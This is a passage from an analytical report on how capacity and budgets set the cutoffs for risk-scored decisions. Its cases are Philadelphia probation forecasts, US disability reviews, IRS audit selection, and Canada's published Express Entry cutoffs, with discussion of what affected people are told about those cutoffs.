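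The leaders became more comfortable partly because new High Risk forecasts were often for people whom officers already supervised at that level. Slightly under half of the high-risk caseload was also in jail on any given day, which left officers with fewer people to see. So someone could be High Risk in 2011 partly because so many other high-risk people were in jail.

A staff shortage in Philadelphia would not have changed any forecast until the next model came into use, whereas in the invented office two absent caseworkers raise the cutoff the following week. While a model was in use, a person's forecast depended on his own record and not on who else arrived that month. Two men's features therefore fully explained why one was High Risk and the other Low, but not why a one-in-five chance of a serious offence should count as high. The department's staffing is a large part of the reason, and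 nothing in either man's file would reveal it.

The criticism that a feature-only reason suggests a fixed standard has to change a little here, because Philadelphia did have a fixed standard, at least for a year or so at a time. The danger is that people would mistake it for a judgement about how much risk is too much, when the leaders had accepted a higher boundary than their own first answer implied, to suit the number of officers.

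### What people hear in "high risk"

The linguist Christopher Kennedy, in *Vagueness and Grammar* (2007), separates relative adjectives such as "tall" from absolute ones such as "wet". A towel with any water on it is wet, but whether a child is tall depends on a standard supplied by context, such as the usual height for that age. "High" is also a relative adjective. A probationer's risk might be high compared with that of other probationers, high enough to justify a weekly visit, or high enough to place them among the 15 per cent whom officers have time for. Someone told only that the risk is "high" has to work out which standard applies.

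Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) helps explain which one the listener will choose. Grice argued that people interpret a remark by assuming that the speaker is being relevant and giving as much information as the occasion requires. A probationer who hears "You have to come in every week because you're high risk" will assume that the risk is what makes the visits necessary, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned the number of officers if it had mattered. The officer has not said anything false. He could add "that is, in the top 15 per cent, which is as many as we can see" without contradicting himself, and Grice used this kind of test to distinguish what a speaker implies from what the speaker says.

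Experiments suggest that people rely heavily on such labels. In *Same Score, Different Message* (2014), Jorge Varela, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues gave 211 people reporting for jury duty a short tutorial on the Static-99R, a ten-item scale for estimating whether a sexual offender will reoffend. Each then read about an offender who had scored either 1 or 6. One group learned only his category, low or high. A second learned how his risk compared with that of other sexual offenders, and a third learned what percentage of offenders with his score had reoffended. The first group rated the offender with a 6 as more dangerous than the one with a 1. In the other two groups, the score made no significant difference to the ratings. The offender with a 6 also seemed notably more dangerous to people who read "high" than to those who read the statistics for the same score.

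This could be a point in favour of labels, since readers apparently didn't take in the statistics at all. But it also means that whoever sets the cutoffs between categories strongly influences what readers conclude. These readers were members of the public reading a summary, and a judge who sees such scores every week may understand the statistics better.

But wording affects professionals' decisions too. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor, in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient called Mr Jones. Of those who read that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of committing violence, 21 per cent refused to discharge him, compared with 41 per cent of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would do so. An office that replaces "high risk" with a rate will still have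 to choose how to word it, for example as a percentage or as a count.

The developers of the Static-99R have since changed their categories. In 2017 Karl Hanson and colleagues proposed new ones in which a score of 6 is "well above average", which at least makes the comparison explicit, as a percentile would. "Among the riskiest 15 per cent of new cases" would be an accurate description of Philadelphia's group, but a reader would not learn from it how often people in the group offend, or why the group was limited to 15 per cent.

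### Officers, probationers and courts

The department can reasonably defend basing the cutoff on staffing. Risk has no natural break at which a person becomes dangerous, so the number of people that officers can supervise is a sensible place to put the boundary. A High Risk group covering half the caseload would have been useless. Officers in the high-risk division also know that the category tells them how often to see someone, and its basis in staffing is no secret. Barnes added an argument from fairness in his National Institute of Justice interview, saying that a person may dislike high-risk probation, but at least "the decision was made the same way for everybody".

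That is true of everyone assessed under the same model, but less true of two people with identical records who started probation a few weeks apart, one before the model changed and one after. It would also reassure a probationer only if he knew how the department had made the decision.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How computers are predicting crime* (2017), a court spokesman said the probation department "does not discuss the risk tool or its operation" with individual offenders. The head of the city's public defenders did not know which factors the tool weighed. Charles Hoyt, who ran the department, told the newspaper that the tool no longer used zip codes and that it allowed the department to manage large caseloads with limited resources. He declined to give a full list of factors or release the annual assessments, so it is unclear whether the 15 per cent limit still applied.

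Darnell Gates left jail in 2018 and had to report every week. He did not know that an algorithm had rated him high risk until a reporter told him, in an interview for The New York Times' *An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away* (2020). The probation department later reduced his visits to every two weeks and then to once a month, without telling him why. He could not have known whether the change reflected his conduct, a new forecast or the officers' workload.

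The category a probationer was placed in could matter a good deal. In a trial that began in 2010, Hyatt and Barnes randomly assigned 832 high-risk men to intensive supervision or to a much less restrictive kind. Within a year, 40.5 per cent of the intensive group and 41.6 per cent of the other group faced a new charge. But "11.2 percent more" of the intensive group absconded, and 12.3 per cent more spent time in the county jail. The trial covered all kinds of high-risk men, not only those near the cutoff, so it gives only a rough idea of how the category affected men near it. For those men, the leaders' estimate of their own capacity could have meant a higher chance of jail with no apparent gain in public safety.

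It could also have affected his next forecast. The number of earlier stays in the county jail was the most influential predictor in the 2011 model overall, and more stays went with a higher chance of a High Risk forecast. Someone the department supervised closely because it had room for him might therefore look riskier the next time, just because of his record. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happened.

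The defence is weakest when the category affects court cases. The Inquirer quotes the chief public defender as saying that the ratings were "not introduced in court", but they may still have had an effect there. The New York Times describes an affidavit in which a former probation officer said that, for years, the probation office automatically told the jail not to release high-risk probationers arrested on new charges. The county denied this and said that supervisors reviewed every such order. Berk told the newspaper that "the warranty doesn't apply anymore" if officials used the algorithm for a decision other than the one he designed it for.

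His warning applies to the high-risk cutoff as well as to the accuracy of the forecast. A judge deciding whether to hold someone after an arrest has no high-risk division to fill, and no reason to use a cutoff that probation managers chose to keep their officers' caseloads manageable. She needs to know how many people with a similar forecast went on to commit a serious offence, and over what period. In *Judicial Decision Thresholds for Violence Risk Management* (2003), John Monahan and Eric Silver showed judges groups of psychiatric patients whose rates of violence ranged from 1 to 76 per cent, and asked for the lowest rate at which they would authorise a short-term commitment to hospital. The judges most often chose 26 per cent. That figure doesn't apply to Philadelphia, because it concerns different people and a different decision, but the judges could choose it only because they had seen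 the rates.

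## American disability reviews and tax audits: annual budgets and undisclosed scores

Everyone who receives disability benefits from the US Social Security Administration (SSA) can expect a review at some point, whereas most of the Dutch applicants never faced a manual check. The score and the budget affect when an American beneficiary's review comes and how thorough it is.

SSA runs Disability Insurance, which covers disabled people who paid into it while they worked, and Supplemental Security Income, which covers disabled people with low incomes. *Social Security Disability* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the rules for both. Federal law generally requires a review at least every three years for Disability Insurance beneficiaries whose disability is not permanent, and for children who are likely to improve.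 SSA has more freedom over the rest. When someone joins the rolls, a state examiner schedules the first review for 6 to 18 months later if the examiner expects the person's health to improve, three years later if improvement is possible, and five to seven years later if it is not expected.

### A full review or a questionnaire

In a full medical review, a state agency gathers medical records, sometimes sends the person to a doctor, and decides whether the benefit should continue. The alternative is a short questionnaire about recent work, treatment and health. If the answers raise no concern, SSA usually postpones a full review for up to seven years. In fiscal year 2013, a full review cost $1,031 and a questionnaire cost $13. About 19 per cent of that year's full reviews ended the benefit.

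SSA makes most of these choices with statistical models that score each case for the likelihood of medical improvement. SSA told Congress in a 2012 written answer that the main variables were age, time on the rolls, type of impairment and number of earlier full reviews. *Social Security Disability* (2003), an earlier GAO report with the same main title, adds reported earnings, which greatly raise the chance that a review will end the benefit. A long time on the rolls or a previous review lowers that chance.

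Full reviews go first to cases that the law singles out, such as children turning 18, and then to cases that SSA's own policies prioritise, such as people reaching their first review whom examiners had expected to improve. The remaining places go to people with the highest scores "as resources permit", with insured beneficiaries first, then children on Supplemental Security Income, then adults on the same programme. Everyone else gets a questionnaire or joins the backlog. At the start of each fiscal year (October to September), SSA and the states forecast how many reviews each state can do. SSA then sends out cases every month according to each state's capacity.

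This cutoff moves with capacity, but it applies only to the places left after the priority cases. GAO estimated that the models were the basis for 11 to 60 per cent of the full reviews completed each year from 2003 to 2013. A budget cut can therefore reduce scored reviews by a much larger proportion than total reviews. Suppose there are 400,000 places and priority cases take 200,000 of them. If SSA loses 100,000 places, the total falls by a quarter, but the number filled by score falls by half.

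The cutoff can also differ between people in the same month. An adult on Supplemental Security Income may wait while an insured worker with a lower score gets a full review, because the worker's group comes first. Since each state receives cases according to its own capacity, two people with the same score could also be treated differently because one lives where the state agency is short of examiners. GAO does not say how often this happens, but it follows from how SSA sends out cases.

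### What happened when the money changed

From 1996 to 2002, Congress set money aside for these reviews, and SSA used it to clear a backlog of 4.3 million. The arrangement then expired, and Congress was late in settling the budget for fiscal year 2003. SSA did not know how much money it would have, so it sent fewer cases to the state agencies and froze their hiring and overtime. It needed to process about 1.38 million reviews of both kinds that year to keep up, but expected to process 1.18 million. In July 2003, GAO projected a backlog of about 200,000 by the end of September. In 2016, GAO reported that the backlog for fiscal year 2003 was about 100,000, so the projection may have been too high.

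SSA left those people waiting for reasons unrelated to their medical records. Most were expected to be on Supplemental Security Income, because SSA had chosen to keep up with reviews of the insured group first. An unexpectedly large number of new applications also took up examiners' time. SSA officials told GAO that political pressure led them to put paying new claimants promptly ahead of checking existing ones, and 75 per cent of the state directors surveyed also gave new claims priority. The number of reviews SSA could do therefore depended partly on new applicants, who were not themselves due for review. The hiring freeze could affect reviews for longer than the budget delay, because a new examiner takes one or two years to become proficient.

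Full reviews fell from nearly 670,000 in fiscal year 2003 to fewer than 190,000 in 2007, then recovered to almost 429,000 by 2013. The backlog reached nearly 1.5 million in 2009. Hemmeter, Levere and Wittenburg (2024), who studied children removed from Supplemental Security Income, attribute the decline that began in 2003 to "funding shortfalls and priority shifts". They describe a substantial rise in reviews from 2015, when SSA began to work through the backlog. Neither GAO report gives the lowest score selected in any year, so it is unknown how far the cutoff moved. It very probably rose in at least some groups as the number of reviews fell.

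The same thing happened in 2024. On 30 May, Cronenberg (2024), in *CDRs halted for remainder of FY 2024*, told fellow representatives of disability claimants that SSA's local offices would send the states no more full reviews until the new fiscal year. According to a staff instruction, SSA's *2024 Full Medical CDR Workload*, SSA cut its 2024 target in June from 575,000 full reviews to 375,000 so that staff could work on new claims and first appeals. It moved most pending cases into a holding queue, apart from listed exceptions such as suspected fraud. In October it sent about 80,000 of the queued cases back to local offices, where staff phoned beneficiaries to update the files.

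The pause gave some people extra months of benefit. In one example from the instruction, a beneficiary had ignored every request for a form before the pause. The state agency had to contact her again once work resumed, and if she still did not reply, her benefit would end from a date based on the new contact, in fiscal year 2025. Someone who had also failed to respond, but whose file had reached the same stage a few months earlier, could have lost the benefit in 2024.

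Capacity is set to change again. Perrine (2026), SSA's chief communications officer, announced in *Update on Medical Continuing Disability Review Processing* that SSA would start moving the reviews from the states to a federal unit and hire more staff for it. Perrine wrote that the change "does not change the eligibility rules for disability benefits". That is true, but with more reviewers, SSA would probably do full reviews of people whose scores would previously have brought them a questionnaire or a longer wait, and some of them would then lose their benefits.

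### A reason that does not mention risk

A federal regulation, reproduced by Casemine (2016), requires SSA to tell people "why we are reviewing your eligibility". SSA's *Cover Notice Exhibit* (2001), the letter sent with the questionnaire, says the agency must regularly review people's cases and adds, "It is time for us to review your case." For full reviews of people whose health SSA did not expect to improve, SSA's *Exhibits of Continuing Disability Review (CDR) Notices in Medical Improvement Not Expected* (2022) provides letters that similarly say, "Periodically, we must review the cases of people who are receiving disability benefits". None of these letters mentions a score or a budget.

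SSA's letter tells the beneficiary that she is due for a review, as everyone on the rolls is sooner or later. This truthfully explains why SSA is reviewing her at all, without revealing anything about the model. SSA does not tell her that she looks suspicious or that her risk is above some line, so this is not the kind of feature-only reason that caused trouble in the earlier cases.

Being due does not explain why she has to go through a full review when her neighbour got a questionnaire, or why SSA chose this year. In 2009, nearly 1.5 million other people were also due, and SSA left them in the backlog. By Hesslow's test, being due is like the oxygen in the barn, because it was present in all those cases without producing a review. The score explains why she and her neighbour were treated differently. If she was overdue for two years before the letter came, the budget probably explains the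 timing.

The word "must" is also slightly too strong. SSA can waive the three-year requirement state by state, and GAO reports that it does so for many cases. The law is the reason reviews exist, but it may not have required this one this year.

Still, I don't think the letter is seriously misleading, if only because a reader is unlikely to draw a false conclusion from it about her own health or conduct.

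The agency's advance notices are more open to criticism. SSA's *"CDR" UTIs* (2017), a list of standard wording, includes a notice that tells a parent SSA expects the child's health to improve and adds, "Therefore, we will review your child's case in" a stated month. An SSA leaflet archived in 2020 likewise says that how often it reviews a case depends on the condition and whether it is expected to improve. Both documents give feature-only reasons for the timing of a review, but a budget cut can make the stated month wrong. A parent who hears nothing that month might conclude that SSA has changed its mind about the child's health. Adding "if we have enough staff" to the notice would prevent this misunderstanding.

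The questionnaire's covering letter says that the answers will help SSA decide when to do a full review. Staff instructions from SSA (2026) show that the decision also depends on the person's score. If the answers suggest that nothing has changed, SSA puts off the full review for people with low scores but goes ahead with it for people with medium or high scores, even if their answers are identical. About 5 per cent of returned questionnaires also lead to a full review as a check on the process, even when the answers would justify putting it off. For those people, "we chose your form as part of a routine sample" would be a better explanation than one about their health.

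According to the same instructions, SSA prints the score on most of the questionnaires it sends out. It appears on the front, in lines meant for a scanner, as a number up to 9999 alongside a code for high, medium or low. SSA publishes the key to these lines in its online staff manual, so a determined beneficiary might be able to find her own score. She still would not know the lowest score selected for a full review in her state and group that year, which she would need to make sense of her own.

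### How the Internal Revenue Service picks returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit anyone who files a tax return, but it doesn't audit most returns. Nobody is due for an audit, so the IRS has no equally simple reason to give for choosing someone. The main exception is its research programme, which audits a statistically representative sample to measure compliance. The IRS can truthfully tell taxpayers in that sample that it didn't choose them out of suspicion.

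The results of those research audits feed the discriminant function, a formula that the IRS has used since 1969 to score returns. In its simplest form, a discriminant function is a weighted sum,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ,

where each x is an item on the return, such as income or a deduction. Statisticians choose the weights so that the sum separates, as well as possible, the returns that need correcting from those that don't. The IRS keeps its own items and weights secret.

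The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, describes the next step in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). Returns selected with the formula go to classification in descending order of score. Classification means deciding which items, if any, deserve an audit and what type of employee should do it. Experienced staff used to classify individual returns by hand, but different employees given the same returns reached different results. A machine-learning model now does this work. It estimates what each line of the return should contain, compares that with what the taxpayer reported, and passes the three most doubtful items to the examiner, who can ignore them or add others.

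Because one model selects returns and another may pick the issues to examine, an explanation can easily confuse what an audit is about with why the return was selected. Suppose an examiner tells a taxpayer that the IRS is looking at her travel expenses. A second model may have flagged those expenses after the first had already selected her return, so they need not be the reason it was selected.

Audit selection depends on a yearly work plan as well as the scores. The Internal Revenue Manual, the agency's published handbook, describes how planners divide examiners' time among classes of return, which are defined by features such as income or assets. Returns selected using the discriminant function made up about 29 per cent of the field audits of individuals and small businesses closed in fiscal year 2023, and the share varies widely from year to year.

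### What the newer models do, and what is known about staffing

TIGTA also examined models that select returns. One for individuals, still in a pilot, brought in more tax per examiner hour than the existing method, but more of its audits ended with no change to the tax. The IRS had not decided whether to use it. Since 2021, another model has selected returns from corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million, mainly to train new examiners. A third assesses risk in very large partnerships and helped narrow 1,617 potential cases for tax year 2021 to 82 audits of partnerships with average assets of more than $10 billion.

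These models learn what a normal return looks like from current returns, without using the results of past audits. A high score therefore means only that a return is unusual, not that similar returns have usually turned out to be wrong. TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether the models did better than the methods they replaced. But nearly half of the corporate audits selected with an earlier formula and closed between fiscal years 2015 and 2018 ended with no change.

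Staffing affects how many returns the IRS audits. Corporate returns that staff classify as high risk become available to audit teams only as the teams have room for them. The IRS estimated that using a model to classify individual returns freed 14 employees to do audits, which could bring in about $26 million a year. It had planned to raise the audit rate for large, complex partnerships from 0.1 per cent for tax year 2019 to 1 per cent for 2026. TIGTA thought this unlikely, because Congress had cut the agency's Inflation Reduction Act funding from $79.4 billion to $37.6 billion and the agency was losing staff.

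TIGTA does not state in its published report that the cutoff itself moves, but the report is heavily redacted, so the omission is little evidence either way. Taking fewer returns in descending order of score would raise the lowest score taken, but the IRS might instead cut audits selected by other methods, and classification can remove returns with high scores. Policy may also hold the number of returns taken steady when staffing rises. A former Treasury Secretary directed the IRS not to raise audit rates above historical levels for households with incomes below $400,000, so hiring more examiners would not necessarily have lowered the cutoff for them.

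Taxpayers get only general information about audit selection. IRS Publication 1, which explains their rights, says that being selected does not suggest dishonesty. Publication 556 says that a high score under the discriminant function means a high potential for a change in the tax owed. Neither booklet gives the taxpayer's own score or the score that led to selection.

### The argument for keeping the cutoff secret

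A taxpayer who knows the cutoff and can work out her own score can cheat while keeping her score just below it, and the IRS then audits people who were less careful. Secrecy also deters cheating by people whom the IRS would never have audited, because they cannot be sure they will not be. TIGTA similarly says that people's beliefs about the risk of being caught affect what they report, even if nobody examines their returns.

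Congress accepted this argument in 1981. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had sided with Philip and Susan Long, who wanted data from the IRS's compliance research. Congress responded by amending section 6103(b)(2) of the tax code so that no law requires the IRS to disclose standards "used or to be used" for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure "will seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement". In *Gillin v. IRS* (1992), another appeals court let the agency withhold a taxpayer's own score.

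The argument is strong against publishing the formula. Its strength against publishing the cutoff depends on what else the taxpayer knows. Suppose an honest return would score 50, each $1,000 of false deductions adds one point, and the IRS audits returns that score 70 or more. The taxpayer cheats in steps of $1,000.

| What the taxpayer knows | Largest false deduction sure to stay below the cutoff |
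|---|---|
| The formula and this year's cutoff, 70 | $19,000 |
| The formula and last year's cutoff, 70, which can move by up to 5 points | $14,000 |
| The formula, and that the cutoff is between 55 and 85 | $4,000 |
| This year's cutoff, but not the formula | She cannot tell |
| Only that the IRS lacked the staff to audit more returns | She cannot tell |

She can't interpret a cutoff of 70 without the formula, because she doesn't know the scale. If she has the formula, even last year's cutoff raises the safe amount from $4,000 to $14,000. Revealing a cutoff after the period therefore gives away less than revealing the formula, but it is not always harmless. An old cutoff is less useful to a cheat when the cutoff moves a lot. If it could move by 15 points, last year's figure would leave the same range of 55 to 85, and the safe amount would fall back to $4,000. Taxpayers most need to hear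 about cutoffs that swing widely with staffing, and old figures for those cutoffs are also the least useful for evasion.

A defender of secrecy can reply that the formula may leak, and that risk is a good reason to leave individual scores out of letters. A tax preparer with thousands of clients can see which returns the IRS audits and roughly guess what raises the score. If the formula were a weighted sum of 20 items, a preparer who knew the items could calculate every weight from the exact scores of about 20 sufficiently different returns. The cutoff alone would reveal much less about the formula.

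Delay would also help. The IRS normally has three years after a return is filed to assess more tax, so it could wait at least that long before publishing a cutoff. By then it might have changed the formula, and the old cutoff would be on a scale no longer in use. That would make it less useful to honest taxpayers too, who might learn more from the share of returns selected in their class. The words "used or to be used" cover past standards, so section 6103(b)(2) could still protect an old cutoff. But the Secretary would have to determine that releasing it would seriously impair enforcement, and the sentence does not forbid the IRS to publish it voluntarily.

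A bare statement that capacity limited the selection is easier to defend. It gives no score, weight or cutoff, so it seems unlikely to count as a selection standard. The IRS already publishes audit rates by type and size of return in its annual Data Book, so revealing that examiners are scarce would probably do little to weaken deterrence. The agency would have to make sure that the statement was true of the audit in question, since a directive or a sampling plan, rather than capacity, might have set the number of audits.

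Cheating is a much smaller risk in some selection systems. Canada publishes the lowest score invited in each round of Express Entry, its system for choosing skilled immigrants, where applicants want to score above the cutoff. Social Security beneficiaries, like taxpayers, usually want to score below the cutoff, but beneficiaries cannot change their age, their time on the rolls or the number of reviews they have already had. They could hide their earnings, or work less to avoid a full review, which would be a reason to keep the weight on earnings secret. SSA could still tell a beneficiary that she was due for review, that her score put her ahead of others who were also due, and that the year's budget paid for a limited number of full reviews.

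## Canada's Express Entry: a moving cutoff that is published

Canada has used and published a cutoff that moves with capacity since January 2015. Its immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses a system called Express Entry to rank people who hope to immigrate as skilled workers, then invites the highest-ranked to apply for permanent residence. Selection here is a benefit, so the people with a grievance are usually those the department did not invite.

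The score comes from a fixed points formula, not from a model trained on past cases. IRCC's *Express Entry Year-End Report 2021* describes how the system worked that year. A candidate filled in an online profile, and the system checked whether she qualified for at least one of three federal programmes. One of these, the Canadian Experience Class, is for people who have done skilled work in Canada. If she qualified, she entered the pool with a score out of 1,200. Up to 600 points were for age, education, language and work experience, and up to 600 were for extras such as nomination by a province, which alone was worth 600. Because the criteria were public, she could work out her score with an online tool and see how many points a higher language test result would add.

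### From a number of invitations to a lowest score

The minister issues instructions for each round. The instructions for 25 November 2020, in IRCC's *Previous Express Entry Ministerial Instructions*, allow 5,000 invitations and require a candidate to rank in the top 5,000. The minister therefore sets k, the number of invitations, which here depends on immigration targets and policy as well as on how many applications staff can process.

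After a round, IRCC publishes the round's type, date and time, the number of invitations, the rank needed and the score of the lowest-ranked candidate invited. It also publishes a tie-breaking date and time. If several candidates have the lowest score, only those who submitted their profiles before the tie-breaking time get an invitation. IRCC's *Rounds of invitations* also shows how many candidates in the pool were in each score range a few days before the round.

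The table below covers rounds for the Canadian Experience Class. Most of the figures for 2020 and 2021 are official results from IRCC's *Ministerial Instructions respecting invitations to apply for permanent residence* (2021) and its counterparts for other rounds. The exact figures for 13 February 2021 come from Thevenot's *Canada invited every single CEC candidate in Saturday Express Entry draw* (2021), in the specialist outlet CIC News. Figures for later rounds come from reports of the official numbers: GetGIS's *IRCC Invites 1,000 CEC Candidates in Nov 26 Express Entry Draw* (2025), Immigration.ca, Moosapeta's *Express Entry* (2025), CIC News (2026) and Sekyi's *Canada Issues 2,500 Invitations for Permanent Residence Through Express Entry* (2026).

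| Round | Invitations | Lowest score invited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2020 | 3,300 | 454 | IRCC |
| 7 January 2021 | 4,750 | 461 | IRCC |
| 21 January 2021 | 4,626 | 454 | IRCC |
| 13 February 2021 | 27,332 | 75 | Thevenot |
| 18 March 2021 | 5,000 | 449 | IRCC |
| 13 May 2021 | 4,147 | 401 | IRCC |
| 14 September 2021 | 2,000 | 462 | IRCC |
| 13 May 2025 | 500 | 547 | GetGIS |
| 8 July 2025 | 3,000 | 518 | GetGIS |
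| 26 November 2025 | 1,000 | 531 | GetGIS |
| 10 December 2025 | 6,000 | 520 | Immigration.ca |
| 16 December 2025 | 5,000 | 515 | Moosapeta |
| January 2026 | 6,000 | 509 | CIC News |
| 15 October 2026 | 2,500 | 519 | Sekyi |

On 13 February 2021, IRCC invited everyone in the pool who qualified for the Canadian Experience Class. IRCC's *Thousands of skilled workers in Canada invited to stay permanently* (2021) puts the number at about 27,300, and the year-end report confirms that the round included all eligible candidates. The cutoff of 75 points was the lowest score among eligible candidates, and nobody had decided that it was enough. The average score among those invited was 415. IRCC also reported a tie-breaking date for the round, but a spokesperson told Thevenot that this was an administrative requirement and that the department had not used it.

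The round emptied the pool of eligible candidates, but by 18 March at least 5,000 candidates again had 449 points or more.

The cutoff moved much less in 2025, but still enough to matter to many people. IRCC held 15 Canadian Experience Class rounds that year, with cutoffs from 515 to 547. A candidate with 530 points would have been above the cutoff in seven rounds and below it in eight.

### One score, several outcomes

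Suppose candidate C submits her profile on 1 August 2025 with 515 points. She qualifies for the Canadian Experience Class but not for any of the special categories that IRCC also invites, and her score doesn't change. Candidate D is identical except that he submits his profile on 1 October.

| Round | Outcome | True reason |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | Neither invited | There were 1,000 invitations, and at least 1,000 eligible candidates had 531 points or more. |
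| 10 December 2025 | Neither invited | There were 6,000 invitations, and at least 6,000 eligible candidates had 520 points or more. |
| 16 December 2025 | C invited | The previous round had removed 6,000 people ranked above her, so the 5,000 invitations reached 515 points. She won the tie because she had submitted her profile before 9 September. |
| 16 December 2025 | D not invited | He had the same score as C but had submitted his profile after 9 September. |
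| January 2026 | D invited | There were 6,000 invitations, enough to reach 509 points. |

Someone with 515 points in October 2026 would have missed out again, because that month's 2,500 invitations stopped at 519.

IRCC issued 1,000 fewer invitations in the second December round than in the first, yet the cutoff fell by five points. Immigration.ca attributes the 2025 cutoffs to supply and demand, and larger rounds do generally reach further down the pool, but each round also changes the pool for the next one. Legit.ng's *Canada opens applications for permanent residence to foreigners* (2026) reports a similar fall in October 2026, when IRCC issued 5,000 invitations in each of two rounds for French speakers and the cutoff dropped from 435 to 407 in 11 days.

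"We had more places this time" would therefore be a false explanation of C's success on 16 December, even though the cutoff depends on capacity. Readers can check this because IRCC publishes the number of invitations alongside the lowest score. From the lowest score alone, they could not tell whether the round was larger or there were fewer high-scoring candidates in the pool.

### What a candidate can do with the figures

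IRCC's *Express Entry rounds of invitations* tells candidates to compare their scores with the details of a round to see how likely they are to be invited. After the 10 December round, C knew that she was five points below the lowest score invited. After the 16 December round, she could also estimate how many candidates were in that five-point gap. The second round invited 5,000 people, nearly all of them probably with scores between 515 and 520, or roughly 1,000 candidates per point. To be invited on 10 December, she would have needed either a few more points or about 5,000 more invitations to be issued. This estimate ignores people who joined the pool between the rounds, but few other applicants in this report could have made even a rough estimate.

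The figures are less useful for deciding whether to wait. From August to November 2025, IRCC held six rounds of 1,000 invitations each, and the cutoff fell only from 534 to 531. C could reasonably have concluded that 515 points would not be enough for a long time, but she received an invitation three weeks after the last of those rounds. Past cutoffs are a good guide only while the department keeps issuing about the same number of invitations.

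Waiting can also lower a candidate's score. Candidates lose points as they get older, language results expire, and a profile lasts for up to 12 months. A candidate close to the cutoff may therefore do better to retake a language test than to wait for a larger round.

C also cannot count exactly how many people are ahead of her. Immigration News Canada (2025) reproduces an official count from November 2025, in which 26,396 of the 244,992 people in the pool had between 501 and 600 points. The count does not show how many of them qualified for the Canadian Experience Class. By March 2026, according to Canadim, the number in that range had fallen to 14,031. The large rounds in December and January probably caused much of the drop, but a candidate could not have predicted the drop from the November count.

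The cutoff still matters after an invitation arrives. Candidates report their own points, and an officer later checks them against documents. According to Thevenot, IRCC recommends that a candidate whose score changes recalculate it and decline the invitation if it is now below the lowest score in her round, because her application might otherwise fail. C had exactly 515 points, so losing one would put her below that score, and she could not know this if the cutoff were not published.

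### Why that number of invitations?

The results of each round show candidates how many invitations IRCC issued, but not why it chose that number. IRCC issued 1,000 invitations on 26 November 2025 and 6,000 two weeks later. Immigration.ca describes the December rounds as a deliberate year-end surge, which fits the numbers but is an outside interpretation.

The department sometimes explains unusual decisions elsewhere. In the February 2021 announcement, it cited travel restrictions and said it wanted to keep workers already in Canada. IRCC's *CIMM* (2021), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, adds that the department could not bring in many overseas applicants while the borders were closed. The department's target that year was 108,500 admissions through its main federal economic programmes. Migrant Rights Network's *27,000 new immigrant invitations* (2021) described the round as a sign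 that the government was hearing the group's calls for permanent status, but also as "not a simple good news story". The round's lowest score, 75, is consistent with either account.

Later that year, travel restrictions had delayed the processing of overseas applications, and the backlog had grown. Because of this backlog, IRCC invited no candidates to the federal skilled programmes from 20 September 2021 until July 2022, though it continued to invite provincial nominees. Even the top-ranked candidate for the Canadian Experience Class could not get an invitation to it during this period. A backlog also led the Dutch benefits office to stop its checks in 2019, but the Canadian government gave the reason in a public report.

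### Separate rounds for separate categories

In June 2022, a change in the law allowed the minister to invite candidates by category, such as occupation or ability in French, if the category served an economic goal. The first such rounds came in 2023. CIC News' *2025* (2026) reports that cutoffs in 2025 ranged from 379 to 481 in rounds for French speakers and from 462 to 510 in health care and social services, compared with 515 to 547 for the Canadian Experience Class.

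The cutoffs for provincial nominees range from 699 to 855, but a nomination itself brings 600 points. A nominee could therefore meet the lowest cutoff with only 99 points from everything else. The published cutoffs can mislead someone who doesn't know the formula into thinking they are much harder to reach than the others.

The cutoffs for different groups were especially far apart in late November 2026. On the 25th, according to CIC News, IRCC invited 6,000 French speakers with scores as low as 401. The next day it invited 600 people with experience in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, with scores as low as 547. If an engineer with 540 points asks why a French speaker with 401 was invited and she was not, the answer is that the government reserved places for French speakers, which her score does not show.

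Business Standard's *Canada Express Entry* (2026) reports that the science and engineering round was the first in more than 31 months. The previous one, in April 2024, issued 4,500 invitations, with a lowest score of 491. Between the two rounds, the department cut the list of eligible occupations from 24 to 11 and dropped software engineers. A software engineer could not get an invitation in the new round with any score, even if her profile had not changed since 2024. A letter saying "your occupation is not eligible" would be accurate, but it would give a feature-only reason, leaving out the policy change that made her ineligible.

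Comparing 491 with 547 is also risky because the formula had changed. NetNewsLedger's *Express Entry Just Changed* (2026) explains that IRCC removed points for job offers in March 2025 and brought them back in a different form on 3 November 2026. *Express Entry Update* (2026), from the Canadian law firm McMillan LLP, says the new factor can add up to 150 points for Canadian work experience or an offer in a well-paid occupation. IRCC paused its rounds while it recalculated everyone's score. IRCC's *Ministerial instructions respecting invitations to apply for permanent residence* therefore advises readers to check which rules were in force on the day of a round.

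Candidates and their advisers complain that all this is hard to follow. Moving2Canada, a website for immigrants, calls Express Entry "one of the toughest systems to follow in real time", citing changing types of round, categories that come and go, long gaps, and cutoffs that swing widely. *Saturday Surprise* (El-Assal, 2021) says the February 2021 round caught even specialists off guard. All of them could see every published cutoff, but they had no notice of what the government would do next.

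The government defends category-based rounds by saying it needs flexibility. In IRCC's *Canada announces 2025 Express Entry category-based draws* (2025), the immigration minister, Marc Miller, said the system was changing to address labour shortages, strengthen the economy and increase French-speaking immigration. A single ranking would not reliably do this. The department could give more points for French, as it did in October 2020, but it could not be sure how many French speakers would reach the top, whereas a separate round guarantees the number. French speakers received 60,500 of the 151,408 invitations issued in 2026 up to 23 November, according to Legit.ng's *Canada Resumes Inviting Workers for Permanent Residence Through Express Entry* (2026).

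I think this is a good reason for having categories, but a weaker one for giving so little notice of the size and timing of rounds. The department consulted the public in August 2026 on the categories for 2027. It could also publish an expected range of invitations for each category and still depart from that range in an emergency such as the pandemic.

### Why other offices may not be able to copy this

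Publishing the cutoff works in Canada partly because candidates know their own scores. If the Dutch benefits office had announced that it had checked every application that scored above 0.7, applicants could not have used the information, because they did not know their scores.

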